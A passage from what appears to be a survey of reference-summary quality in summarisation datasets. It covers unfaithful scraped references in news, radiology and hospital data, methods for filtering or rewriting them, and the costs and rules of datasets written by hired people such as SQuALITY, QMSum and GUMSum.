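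Government reports have a more trivial problem, which is that their summaries can include text that does not summarise anything. Huang and colleagues removed boilerplate from the files they collected for GovReport and inspected 200 reports by hand, but some boilerplate seems to have survived. In a benchmark of model-generated summaries, Zhang and colleagues found one that refers readers to another CRS report about creating national parks, and another that contains the sentence "This report will be updated as events warrant", which also appears in a second summary. They describe these lines as boilerplate from the references, but the models may have learned them from GovReport's references or copied them from the reports. Two examples are also too few to show how common the problem is.

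#### Earlier scans

Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the patient's previous ones and mention the comparison in their reports. A model that has to write the report often receives only the new image, so the reference report can contain information that is missing from the source, as in unfaithful summaries of text.

For *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports, for 18 keywords that suggest a comparison, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "again". They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This probably overstates how many reports refer to an earlier scan, because the most frequent keyword, "change", which appears in 46% of them, can also describe what a single image shows, as in "bony change". Still,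 "unchanged" alone appears in 28.5%, and that word is hard to use without an earlier scan in mind.

Models trained on these reports imitate the comparisons. In one example, a model that had seen a single X-ray wrote that the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest "are stable". Radiologists base such statements on two images, so the model's statement was a guess, which a doctor could mistake for good news.

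To remove the comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to train a small model that marks each word as one to keep or delete. Rewriting the whole collection with GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $92,000. Deleting words costs less, but it cannot correct a phrase such as "heart size is stable", which doesn't give the heart's size. Someone has to look at the image to replace it correctly. A radiologist and two medical students made such replacements for the test reports, but the model could not do so for the training reports. When Ramesh and colleagues retrained a report-writing system on the edited data, its best score on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. Part of this small gain may have come from removing comparisons from the test reports too.

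Researchers were still working on the problem two years later. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used GPT-4 to sort the lines of each report into those that made no comparison with an earlier exam, those that contained only a comparison, and those that mixed a comparison with current findings. GPT-4 then rewrote the mixed lines to keep only the findings from the current scan.

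#### Hospital stays

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that describes the stay and sets out what should happen next. Researchers pair this summary with the notes that staff made during the stay. Dua and colleagues examined 200 of these pairs from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and extracted 33,522 facts from the doctors' summaries. Their checker found support in the notes for only 18.8% of these facts, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% for summaries that two models wrote from the same notes.

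The doctors' unsupported statements may still be correct. They may have decided on a new medicine that day, spoken to the patient, or drawn a conclusion from the whole stay. The test was also strict. The checker divided long notes into pieces and counted a fact as supported only if a single piece stated all of it. It could therefore reject a fact that combined two notes, or a reasonable inference, although both can be faithful. The true share of faithful content is probably higher than 18.8%, but the models faced the same test, so its strictness cannot easily explain the gap between them and the doctors.

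A model that reported every supported fact and nothing else would still miss four-fifths of the reference. Its ROUGE score would not show why. For one of the two models, Dua and colleagues found that ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with the model and doctor's agreement on unsupported facts, but only 0.10 with their agreement on supported ones. More careful doctors would not solve this, because the next doctor needs much of the information they add. Researchers can rewrite the references to match the notes, but the references are then no longer complete discharge summaries.

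## Filtering or repairing scraped references

Dataset makers can still use scraped references, many of which are unfaithful, if software compares each one with its document and removes or corrects the unfaithful ones. Nobody has to write a summary. Scraped datasets are large enough to filter heavily. A filter that rejects a third of XSum's training pairs still leaves 135,000, more than 60 times as many summaries as SQuALITY has. Filtering happens before training, so it works with any model, and the smaller dataset takes less computing power to train on. The approach depends on how well the software recognises unfaithful references.

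### Dropping whole pairs

The simplest filter looks only at names. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, apply it as follows:

1. A program marks the named entities in the reference, such as people, places and organisations. The filter skips dates, times and numbers because writers express them in too many ways to match reliably.
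2. The filter looks for each name in the document. Part of a name is enough, so "Obama" in the document supports "Barack Obama" in the reference.
3. If a name has no match, the filter deletes the sentence that contains it. If the reference has no other sentence, the whole pair goes.

In XSum's cycling pair, "Katie Archibald" would pass because the remaining text contains her surname, but "Paris" would fail, so the filter would drop the pair. The filter removed 34% of XSum's training pairs, 7% of Newsroom's and 0.1% of CNN/DailyMail's. XSum is the only one of the three whose extraction rule cuts a sentence out of the article, so it should lose the most.

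Nan and colleagues trained BART on XSum before and after filtering. The share of names in its summaries that also occur in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 barely changed (45.6 before, 45.4 after). This is a useful gain for very little work, but it is narrow. The measure of success uses the same matching rule as the filter and doesn't check how the names relate to each other, so the headline in which Iran warns the White House, instead of the other way round, would pass.

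A trained classifier can catch such reversals because it classifies the whole statement. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, fine-tuned an entailment model on 761 Gigaword pairs that three people had labelled. It matched the labels on 91.7% of 179 other pairs. They used it to remove every training pair whose first sentence did not seem to entail the headline, which left 2.7 million of the 3.8 million pairs. To restore the original size, they had a model write headlines for the rejected sentences and added these to the training data.

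One person then judged 109 headlines from each model. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 with the original data to 93 with the filtered and refilled data, while ROUGE-1 stayed at about 35.8. The method helped less with Japanese news, where only 49% of the pairs passed the filter. Truthful headlines rose from 98 to 101, a difference too small to mean much, and ROUGE-1 fell from 48.1 to 45.6.

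Giving the model the whole article instead of only its first sentence would repair most of Gigaword's bad pairs without dropping any. Matsumaru and colleagues found that about 70% of the first sentences entail their headlines, but 93% of the full articles do. They decided against using full articles because longer inputs require more compute to train on and might have produced worse headlines, and because the Japanese collection only includes the first three sentences of each article. The first two reasons matter much less now that models can easily read a whole news story.

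Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021), in *The GEM Benchmark*, filtered XSum much more strictly. They trained a classifier on 500 pairs that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had checked, and kept only pairs whose reference the classifier gave a probability above 0.8 of being faithful. This left about 25,000 pairs, 11% of the dataset. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses this version for one of its summarisation tests. But Guo and colleagues point out that Gehrmann and colleagues did not compare models trained on the filtered and original versions, so the benefit of such a strict filter is unknown.

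### SummFC and its three detectors

Guo and colleagues wanted a filter that did not share the blind spots of any single detector. Their dataset, SummFC, covers CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the English part of XL-Sum, and combines the scores of three detectors:

- BERTScore, applied here to the article instead of a reference, finds the most similar word in the article for each word in the summary and averages the similarities.
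- BARTScore is based on the probability that a BART model gives to the summary when it has the article as input.
- DAE (dependency arc entailment) splits the summary into grammatical relations, such as a verb and its subject, and estimates whether the article entails each one.

They first tested the detectors on 2,250 model-written summaries with human labels. DAE was best at detecting information that wasn't in the article, while the other two were better at catching errors about who did what in CNN/DailyMail summaries.

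Each detector removes the 25% of pairs that it scores lowest, and a pair stays only if all three detectors keep it. If the detectors removed pairs independently of one another, 42% of the pairs (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) would remain, and if they all removed the same pairs, 75% would. The actual figures were 58% for XSum, 54% for CNN/DailyMail and 53% for XL-Sum. The detectors therefore overlap more than they would by chance, but each also removes many pairs that the others keep.

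Removing a fixed percentage of pairs takes more from CNN/DailyMail than from XSum, although all three detectors give CNN/DailyMail's references much higher scores and the name filter found almost nothing to remove there. Many of the rejected CNN/DailyMail pairs are probably sound.

SummFC and the name filter probably leave in too many unfaithful XSum pairs. If only 23% of XSum's references are free of hallucinations, as in Maynez and colleagues' sample, at least three-fifths of the XSum pairs in SummFC are unfaithful, as are about two-thirds of those that pass the name filter. The 11% that Gehrmann and colleagues kept could all be faithful, but their filter would still have discarded at least half of the faithful pairs.

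To test SummFC, Guo and colleagues trained the same small BART model on each full dataset, on the SummFC selection, and on a random selection of the same size. Higher scores are better in every column, and a BARTScore closer to zero counts as higher:

| Training data | BERTScore | BARTScore | DAE | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, full | 0.8944 | −2.452 | 0.420 | 21.78 |
| XSum, random 58% | 0.8973 | −2.386 | 0.413 | 20.27 |
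| XSum, SummFC | 0.8982 | −2.383 | 0.447 | 21.50 |
| CNN/DailyMail, full | 0.9346 | −2.577 | 0.900 | 23.77 |
| CNN/DailyMail, random 54% | 0.9332 | −2.662 | 0.905 | 22.80 |
| CNN/DailyMail, SummFC | 0.9364 | −2.600 | 0.907 | 23.67 |

On XSum, SummFC beats the full dataset on all three consistency scores and loses only 0.28 points of ROUGE-2. But the random selection gives about three-quarters of the gain in BERTScore and nearly all of the gain in BARTScore, so only the DAE gain is clearly due to the filter. On XL-Sum, DAE rises by a similar amount, from 0.470 to 0.512. On CNN/DailyMail the changes are tiny, and BARTScore gets slightly worse.

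Guo and colleagues see the results from the random selection as further evidence that too many faulty examples do harm. This is hard to accept, because a random selection should contain the same proportion of faulty examples as the full set. A more likely explanation is that a model changes less when it is trained on less data. BART was originally trained to reconstruct damaged text, so with less summarisation training it may copy more from the source text.

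The consistency scores also come from the detectors used to select the training data. A model trained on references that DAE scores highly will tend to write summaries that DAE scores highly, whether or not a human reader would find them more faithful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human raters.

*Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation* (2024) offers a somewhat more independent test. It trains a model to correct errors in summaries, and finds that both SummFC and the name filter generally give better training data than the unfiltered sets, with SummFC ahead on XSum. The paper's own newer filter did better than either. However, these results also rely on automatic scores.

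### Skipping examples or words during training

Researchers can also change what the model learns from a dataset instead of filtering it beforehand. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, treat a high loss as a sign that a reference may be unfaithful. A reference's loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to it, so less probable references have higher losses. They classified 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts that the source sentence did not contain. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% needed facts missing from the source.

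Loss truncation first trains the model normally on all the data, because early losses are uninformative. It then records the losses of the last 10,000 examples and skips any new example whose loss is among the highest. It needs no detector or labels, so it is the cheapest of the methods and the easiest to use in other languages.

This method can also skip faithful headlines that are surprising for another reason, such as a rare word. Kang and Hashimoto skipped 60% of the examples in their main experiment, but only about 35% needed new facts, so at least a quarter of all the examples were faithful headlines that the model stopped learning from.

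They also give a mathematical argument for the method. Let d measure how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's output from the references, where 0 means that the judge can only guess and 1 means that the judge is always right. Let K measure how badly the model fits the references that remain after the method drops a fraction c of them (K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then

d² ≤ K/2 + 2c + c²

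For a small c, if a model fits the remaining references well, its outputs must also be hard to tell apart from the full set. But with c = 0.6, the last two terms add up to 1.56. Since d can never exceed 1, the formula guarantees nothing in that case, and only experimental results can support the method.

The human ratings of loss truncation are encouraging but hard to interpret. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article, and gave loss truncation an average of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for the references themselves. However, the loss truncation headlines also went through a second step, in which the model wrote many candidates and the program picked one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto report no factuality rating for truncation without this step, so it is unclear how much truncation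 itself contributed.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, skip single words instead of whole examples. They use DAE, which they developed, to find the unsupported words in each XSum reference, and change the training formula to

M₁ log p(w₁ | D) + M₂ log p(w₂ | D, w₁) + … + Mₙ log p(wₙ | D, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where M is 1 for a supported word and 0 for an unsupported one. In the reference about the 2016 London mayoral election, the model would still learn from "London" but no longer from "2016". When seven people rated summaries of 50 articles, 46.5% of their votes went to "factual", compared with 39.1% for loss truncation and 37.4% for ordinary training. Unlike the SummFC experiment, this shows an improvement that people noticed, although most votes still went against the summaries.

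DAE misclassifies many words. On human-labelled summaries, it detected 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. Goyal and Durrett chose the version of DAE that did best on these test data, so its usual accuracy may be lower. Another objection, from Guo and colleagues, is that isolated gaps fit badly with a model that learns from context. The model still receives "2016" as an earlier word when it learns to predict "London", so it is trained to continue sentences that contain an unsupported detail. They prefer to drop the whole pair.

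### The bias towards copied wording

A model can become more faithful just by copying more of the document. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether loss truncation and masking do anything beyond this. They sorted Gigaword's training pairs into four groups by the share of the headline's words that also occur in the source sentence, and trained a separate BART model on each group. None of these four models used any method for improving faithfulness. Three people then judged each of 200 headlines from every model:

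| Training method | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All pairs | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| All pairs, loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| All pairs, masking | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Loss truncation and masking both improve on ordinary training, but they also copy more. Interpolating between the scores for the third quarter and the quarter with the most copying gives an expected score of 87.8% for a model that copies as much as loss truncation, and 87.5% for one that copies as much as masking. Both methods score below these estimates. On WikiHow, a dataset of how-to articles, masking beat models that copied the same amount, but loss truncation did not. Ladhak and colleagues got a better balance of faithfulness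 and rewording on both datasets by generating several summaries and choosing the most reworded one that a detector classified as faithful, so more faithfulness does not always require more copying.

These experiments compared training methods, but the same doubt applies to filters. Ladhak and colleagues found that models which copy more get higher scores from three automatic detectors, including DAE. BERTScore matches each word to the most similar one, so copied words have an advantage there too. Guo and colleagues attribute CNN/DailyMail's high scores to how similar its references are to the articles. They checked that their filter did not favour short references, but they report no such check for references that copy from the article.

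This may lead models to copy more from the source. After filtering and refilling with the headline classifier, the share of words in the generated Gigaword headlines that came from the source sentence rose from 75% to 80%. Some of this increase is desirable, because a good filter removes unsupported additions such as "1932" in the bridge example, but the rest may come from rejecting paraphrases such as "shut". A fair test of a filter therefore needs human judges and a comparison with equally extractive models, like the one Ladhak and colleagues ran.

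### Filtered test sets and small languages

Nan and colleagues filtered their test set as well as their training data. Otherwise, a model could get credit for inventing a name that happened to be in an unfaithful reference. But dropping a reference also drops its article, so the filtered test set may cover a different mix of articles.

For XSum, some of the losses hardly matter, since few people outside research need to summarise an article without its first sentence, but others could distort the results. The articles in SummFC's training selections are 6% to 8% shorter on average than those in the full datasets, possibly because the detectors can only process a limited amount of text, a limitation Guo and colleagues mention. The detectors may therefore mark a fact from the end of a long article as unsupported. If so, a test set filtered this way would contain fewer long articles, even if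 their references were faithful.

Guo and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the filtered test set only for ROUGE-2, which needs references, and calculating their other scores on all the test articles. Anyone who reports ROUGE on a filtered set should say so clearly, because a score on the 11% of XSum that Gehrmann and colleagues kept is not comparable with one on the original test set.

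Filtering is also least practical in languages other than English, where scraping has been most valuable. Guo and colleagues cannot apply their filter to the other languages in XL-Sum because detectors such as DAE depend on human labels that exist only in English. Matsumaru and colleagues had no large entailment dataset for Japanese, so they paid crowd workers to label 12,000 pairs, and still got a less accurate classifier than in English (83.9%). For most of XL-Sum's languages, 12,000 pairs would be most or all of the training data, so a team with the money to have them checked might do better to spend it on new summaries.

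### Rewriting the references

Some datasets have too few faithful references for a filter to leave much behind. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) notes that almost every reference in its hospital data contains something unsupported. Adams, Elhadad and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, therefore rewrite the faulty sentences and keep every pair. Their references are the sections of discharge summaries that describe the hospital stay, and the source documents are the notes from that stay. The method has four steps:

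1. Match each reference sentence with up to five similar sentences in the notes.
2. Accept the sentence if the notes support all its medical terms and the similarity is high enough. Only 41% of sentences pass.
3. Damage the accepted sentences by deleting words and swapping medical terms, then train a model to restore them with the help of the matching notes.
4. Have this model write ten versions of each rejected sentence, and keep one that is close to the notes.

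For example, one reference sentence said that a patient with a cough had received two medicines that were not in the matching notes. The model's version left out the medicines, kept the cough and added that she was on BiPAP, a breathing machine that the notes mention.

Adams and colleagues compared summarisers trained on the rewritten references with several alternatives. They measured the share of medical terms in the output that the notes did not support, and the share of the reference's supported terms that the output included. A clinician also rated ten summaries from each of three systems for consistency with the notes:

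| Training references | Unsupported terms | Supported terms included | Consistency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% | 1.5 |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 47.4% | Not rated |
| Unsupported terms masked | 33.8% | 47.7% | Not rated |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 46.9% | 3.2 |
| Rewritten | 5.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 |

Loss truncation and masking hardly help when most sentences are faulty. Rewriting scores far better than filtering on the automatic measures, but the clinician saw only a small difference. These measures may overrate rewriting, because the method uses similar ones to select its rewritten sentences. Copying also scores very well on them. When Adams and colleagues replaced each unsupported sentence with the most similar one from the notes, the rate of unsupported terms fell to 5.4%, but this added stray headings and long lists of measurements to the summaries.

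Unlike filtering, rewriting can reduce coherence. The clinician rated the summaries' coherence at 2.7, down from 3.5 for the original references, probably because the method revises each sentence separately. This evidence is thin because it comes from one rater and ten patients, but even that small evaluation took four full days.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, cleaned 100 references by hand instead of rewriting them automatically. The references were instructions that doctors write for patients leaving hospital, each paired with a short account of the stay. Two senior medical students marked 286 unsupported or wrong details, which the researchers then removed or replaced. Each student spent 30 hours marking and another 6 settling disagreements. At that rate, checking all 100,175 pairs in the dataset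 would take about 72,000 hours.

Llama 2, an open model, averaged 2.60 unsupported details per summary when trained on just 100 original references and 1.55 when trained on the cleaned versions, without leaving out more key facts. GPT-4, given only five references as examples, averaged 0.70 with the originals and 0.40 with the cleaned ones, or 14 unsupported details against 8 across the 20 test patients. Cleaned examples were hardly better for GPT-4 than none, since with no examples it added 9 unsupported details and left out the fewest key facts.

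### Using large language models as cleaners

Large language models could do this checking at the scale of a scraped dataset, but GPT-4 was not accurate enough. Hegselmann and colleagues asked it to find the details the students had marked in the doctors' summaries. It found about a fifth of them, and only about a fifth of its flags were correct. The task is also hard for people, since the two students, working independently, agreed on only about half of the details in their final list.

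Detectors have improved since then. The best of the small open models that Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested in 2026 is accurate enough to remove many bad one-sentence references, but not accurate enough to filter long summaries reliably. Larger models can read a whole article at once, which removes one likely reason for SummFC's bias against long articles. They also work in many languages that have no labelled entailment data.

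A better detector does not settle the other objections by itself. A language model should be less likely than a word-matching score to reject "shut" for "closed", but researchers still need to compare its selections with equally extractive ones. The evaluation would also be circular, as SummFC's was, if the same model or a closely related one both cleaned the references and scored the results. Rewriting references, unlike filtering them, keeps every article in the test set. But if a model rewrites most of the sentences, the references are largely model-written and can contain that model's errors.

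## Hiring people to write the summaries

Scraped references are unfaithful mainly because their writers had more text, more knowledge or different aims than the dataset maker assumes. Paying people to write new summaries addresses these causes directly. The writers read the same text the model will receive, and their only job is to summarise it. The dataset maker can ban outside knowledge, return summaries that break the rules, and stop hiring writers who keep breaking them. The maker can also choose subjects for which no summaries exist yet, and texts that anyone may copy and share.

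All this costs money, so researchers who build such datasets spend much of their effort keeping down the cost of a good summary.

### NIST's assessors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) in the 2000s and had its own assessors write the reference summaries. Under the rules in NIST's *DUC 2004*, they wrote a summary of at most 75 characters for each news article and one of at most 665 characters for each group of about ten articles on the same event.

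The next year's task was much harder. According to Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005*, the summariser had to use 25 to 50 newspaper articles to answer a question in no more than 250 words. One topic asked what American tobacco companies had done to expand overseas in the early 1990s and how their parent companies had fared. Ten assessors wrote nine summaries for each of 20 topics and four for each of the other 30. At about five hours each, the 300 summaries took some 1,500 hours.

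NIST wanted several summaries per topic because people disagree about what a summary should include. In earlier years it had compared each system's output with a single human summary. The overall rankings were stable when averaged over many topics, but a developer could not tell from one person's summary what another reader would want. NIST reduced the disagreement by giving everyone the same question and specifying whether the answer should be general or detailed. It then collected as many summaries as it could afford, to show how much variation remained. Two years later, NIST still gave each topic to four assessors, according to its *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. *DUC in context*, a review of the first six years, concludes that most of the human summaries were clearly better than most of the automatic ones.

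A hired writer's summary can still be unfaithful to the model's source document if the writer and the model work from different texts. In one part of the 2004 competition, the human summarisers worked from professional translations of Arabic news, while one required set of system summaries was based on machine translations. If the machine translation garbled a name, the reference could contain a correct name that did not appear in the system's input. Wang and colleagues created a similar mismatch when they tested BART on SQuALITY, because BART could process only about the first fifth of each story, though today's models can process all of it.

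### How SQuALITY's writers worked

Wang and colleagues looked for documents that were long, rich enough for several summaries, legal to distribute, and readable for anyone with a college education. They settled on science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, written between the 1930s and the 1970s. Each story went through these steps:

1. One writer reads the story and sets four questions about it. A good question draws on several parts of the story and does not invite much speculation beyond the text. Writers can use templates, such as one that asks how two characters are related. The fifth question is always "What is the plot of the story?"
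2. Four writers, including the one who set the questions, each answer all five. An answer must have 75 to 500 words and must not copy the story's sentences.
3. Each writer reviews the other three writers' answers. The reviewer marks typos and factual errors, ranks the three answers to each question, and gives written advice on every answer.
4. The researchers combine the rankings and pay bonuses. The best answer to a question earns $2.50, and the others earn $1.25, $0.75 and $0.50. Reviewers earn $0.50 for each pair of answers that they put in the same order as the combined ranking.
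5. The writers receive the advice before they start their next batch.

Wang and colleagues released the resulting 2,000 summaries under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

The review motivates writers well but is less well designed for catching unfaithful statements. Wang and colleagues told reviewers to rank answers by how correctly they answered the question, how many relevant details they included, and how widely they drew on the story. A complete answer with one invented detail could therefore rank above a shorter answer with none. The researchers do not describe anyone correcting the marked errors before release. They report that reviewers agreed with the combined ranking on 76% of pairs, but that ranking includes each reviewer's own opinion, so two independent reviewers would probably agree less often.

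The summaries seem to have been accurate anyway. In a later test, four of the freelancers who had written for the dataset rated a sample of the summaries, though never their own, and gave them an average of 94 out of 100 for correctness. The instructions defined an error as anything that the story does not state, strongly imply or entail.

Good writers were hard to find on the usual crowd-work sites, where people do small tasks for little pay. Wang and colleagues instead hired 11 freelancers through Upwork, a site for longer contracts, and 7 undergraduates from their own university. Upwork applicants studied an example and completed a practice task in a paid interview, and the best third were hired. Most of the freelancers were native English speakers in the US, and many had humanities degrees and experience as copywriters or editors. The students earned a flat $20 an hour because their contracts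 did not allow bonuses.

The freelancers wrote slightly better summaries than the students, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger pool of applicants. However, some freelancers quit, and some complained that other jobs on Upwork paid more. The students all stayed, but the researchers had to plan the work around the students' exams.

### What a summary costs

For each story, a freelancer earned the following on average:

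| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Writing five summaries | $13.00 |
| Bonuses for writing | $6.25 |
| Reviewing fifteen summaries | $8.00 |
| Bonuses for reviewing | $5.57 |
| Total | $32.82 |

Dividing this by five gives $6.56 per summary, which the paper reports as about $6. At the freelancers' rate, the whole dataset would have cost about $13,000, not counting the interviews or the researchers' time.

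The price is this low because nobody reads a story for the sake of a single summary. Writers needed 20 to 40 minutes to read a story, 40 to 120 minutes to read it and write all five answers, and another 20 to 30 minutes for the reviews. Taking the middle of each range gives 30 minutes of reading, 50 of writing and 25 of reviewing. That is 105 minutes for $32.82, or about $18.75 an hour. The table shows what a summary would have cost at the same hourly rate if Wang and colleagues had organised the work differently:

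| Arrangement | Minutes per summary | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Five summaries per reader, writers review each other | 21 | $6.56 |
| Five summaries per reader, separate reviewers | 27 | $8.44 |
| One summary per reader, writers review each other | 45 | $14.07 |
| One summary per reader, separate reviewers | 75 | $23.44 |

Having a writer produce five summaries from one reading saves more than half the cost, and having writers review each other's work saves more because they already know the story. These are rough figures. A freelancer who took the longest reported times would have earned only about $13 an hour, which may explain the complaints about pay.

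As a side effect of the method, four of every five summaries answer a specific question instead of covering the whole story. A dataset maker who needs only general summaries cannot spread the reading across several summaries in this way.

At $6 each, new references for XSum's 204,045 training articles would cost about $1.2 million, which is more than most university groups could pay but not much for a large AI company. News articles are quicker to read, but with only one reference for each, writers couldn't spread the reading time over several summaries.

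### Instructions and checks in other datasets

SQuALITY is one of several datasets whose makers had people write the references. Three others differ from it in how strictly they told writers to keep to the text and in who checked the results:

| Dataset | Source documents | Writers | Summaries | Checks on the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 100 short stories | 11 freelancers and 7 students | 2,000 | Writers review each other |
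| QMSum | 232 meeting transcripts | 12 students | 1,808 | Experts review everything |
| SAMSum | 16,369 invented chats | Language experts | 16,369 | Format and spelling of names |
| GUMSum | 213 texts in 12 genres | The researchers and their students | 213, plus second summaries for 24 texts | A teaching assistant and the course instructor |

SAMSum is by far the largest and has the loosest instructions. For *SAMSum Corpus*, Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) wanted summaries of messaging-app conversations, but existing dialogue collections were too technical, too long or too much like speech. They had linguists invent chats like their own everyday ones, then asked language experts to summarise them. The summaries had to be fairly short, contain the important information, name the speakers and use the third person. None of these four rules told the writers to avoid adding information.

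Gliwa and colleagues tested the quality of the chats but not of the summaries. Two linguists looked at 50 chats and agreed that 94% resembled real messages and could be summarised. The paper's sample pair shows the kind of error in a summary that such a test can miss. In the chat, a man writes that he has been dreaming about a restaurant's seafood tagliatelle since his last visit. The reference summary states as a fact that the tagliatelle "are very good". The chat supports only the weaker statement that he likes it, though few readers would mind the difference.

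For *QMSum*, Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2021) recruited 12 undergraduates to annotate transcripts of product design meetings, academic group meetings and parliamentary committees. The students marked the main topics of each meeting, wrote questions from a list of templates, and answered them in 20 to 150 words. Above all, the answers had to agree with the transcript, and students could not even write "he" or "she" if a speaker's gender was unclear. Experts had to approve each student's annotation of a trial meeting before the student could continue, and they reviewed all the later work.

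The students also recorded which parts of the transcript each answer drew on, which makes the answers much easier for someone else to check, since the transcripts average about 9,000 words. However, Wang and colleagues point out that having writers review each other scales more easily than having experts review everything, and QMSum has only one reference for each question.

*GUMSum* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) has the strictest rules. The summary writers had to produce one sentence of at most 380 characters that could replace reading the text. They could not add anything that was not in the text, even if they were fairly sure it was true. For example, one summary describes people debating the length of "Snyder's movie about Batman and Superman". The writer presumably knew the film's title and that the debate took place on Reddit, but the text gives neither. A rule like this would have excluded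 most of the unsupported details that Hasan and colleagues found in XL-Sum.

Another GUMSum rule is that writers should keep the text's own words instead of using synonyms. If the text says robbers "plundered" a vault, the summary should not say they "robbed" it. This prevents small changes in meaning, but a model trained on the summaries also learns to copy. Someone who wants summaries in simpler language than the original would need different references.

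Even under these rules, writers made mistakes. Liu and Zeldes wrote the first summaries together with students in one of their courses, and later paid 12 students $20.29 an hour to evaluate the summaries of the 24 test texts and write a second one for each. In one of the second summaries, the space shuttle Discovery is still awaiting retirement, although in the article it is already retired. Most of the faults the students found in human summaries were much smaller. One student objected to "she" for a video blogger who never mentions her pronouns, and another to "Washington" without "DC".

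By 2025, 48 of GUMSum's texts had five human summaries each. *References Matter* found that these resemble each other more than the human summaries in DUC 2004 or SummEval do, probably because GUMSum's rules leave writers less choice.

*References Matter* also compares scraped references with commissioned ones. For each article, SummEval has the original CNN/DailyMail highlights and ten summaries written by crowd workers. When the paper scored the highlights against these ten summaries, they did worse on word-matching measures such as ROUGE than the output of all but one of the models tested. Much of the gap may be due to the clipped style of bullet points, because the highlights scored about as well as the output of recent language models on BERTScore, which compares meaning. Still, the crowd workers evidently wrote something quite different from what the news site had published.

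### Too few summaries, from too few people

The most common objection to hiring writers is that the resulting datasets are small. SQuALITY has only 39 stories for training, and even SAMSum is less than a tenth the size of XSum.

However, a few examples are enough to adapt a model that can already summarise. Liu and Zeldes tested BRIO, a model trained on XSum, and got a ROUGE-1 score of 27.8 on GUMSum. After further training on just 165 GUMSum texts, it scored 37.3, compared with 31.1 for GPT-3 without such training and 38.9 for the second human summaries. Before the further training, BRIO began its summary of an ordinary conversation with a phrase about a series of letters from journalists, which it must have learned from the BBC. The phrase disappeared afterwards. Part of the gain in ROUGE reflects a better match in length and style. On BLEURT, a measure of meaning trained on human ratings,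 the model still scored well below the human writers (44.3 against 50.2).

A test set can be more useful with several references for each of a few documents than with one reference for each of many. *References Matter* found that on SummEval, the common version of ROUGE, which scores a summary against its best-matching reference, needs five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore does with one. Hired writers can produce ten independent summaries of the same article, which scraping cannot provide.

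Using more references makes a ranking more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. On SQuALITY, Wang and colleagues found that automatic scores matched human ratings no better with all four references than with fewer. *References Matter* found that more references improved the match on SummEval, where it tested older systems, but not on GUMSum, where it tested recent language models.

The four references for each SQuALITY question cover only a small part of what a good writer might say. Two answers to the same question share on average 33% of their distinct words and 9% of their word pairs, compared with 20% and 3% for answers about different stories. Sharing a story and question therefore makes surprisingly little difference to the wording.

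The other complaint about size is that too few people write the summaries. Eighteen people wrote all of SQuALITY, and Wang and colleagues warn that a high score on it shows only that a model is competent in mainstream US English. The bonuses may narrow the style further, since they reward writers for pleasing each other. But scraped datasets have the same problem. XSum's references, for example, all follow the BBC's house style. Dataset makers who hire writers can add variety by hiring different people, but they can't change the style of articles already in the BBC's archive.

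Hiring writers may matter most for small languages. At $6 each, replacing XL-Sum's 1,101 Scottish Gaelic references would cost only about $6,600. Finding enough qualified writers would be the hard part, and they might charge more. For languages whose scraped pairs are mostly poor, such as Telugu, even a few hundred careful summaries could be more useful than the existing thousands.

### Writers who use language models

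A more recent problem is that hired writers may use a language model to write the summaries. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts, each about 100 words long, for $1 each. The researchers trained a classifier to tell human summaries of the same abstracts, taken from a 2019 study, from summaries they generated with ChatGPT. They then applied it to the workers' summaries.

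The classifier rated 21 of the summaries (46%) as more likely than not to come from a language model. It still flagged 15 (33%) when the threshold was raised to a probability of 98%. The researchers had also recorded the workers' keystrokes. At the stricter threshold, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that it did not often mislabel human writing. But with so few summaries the estimates are imprecise, and the true figure behind the 33% estimate could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 45%.

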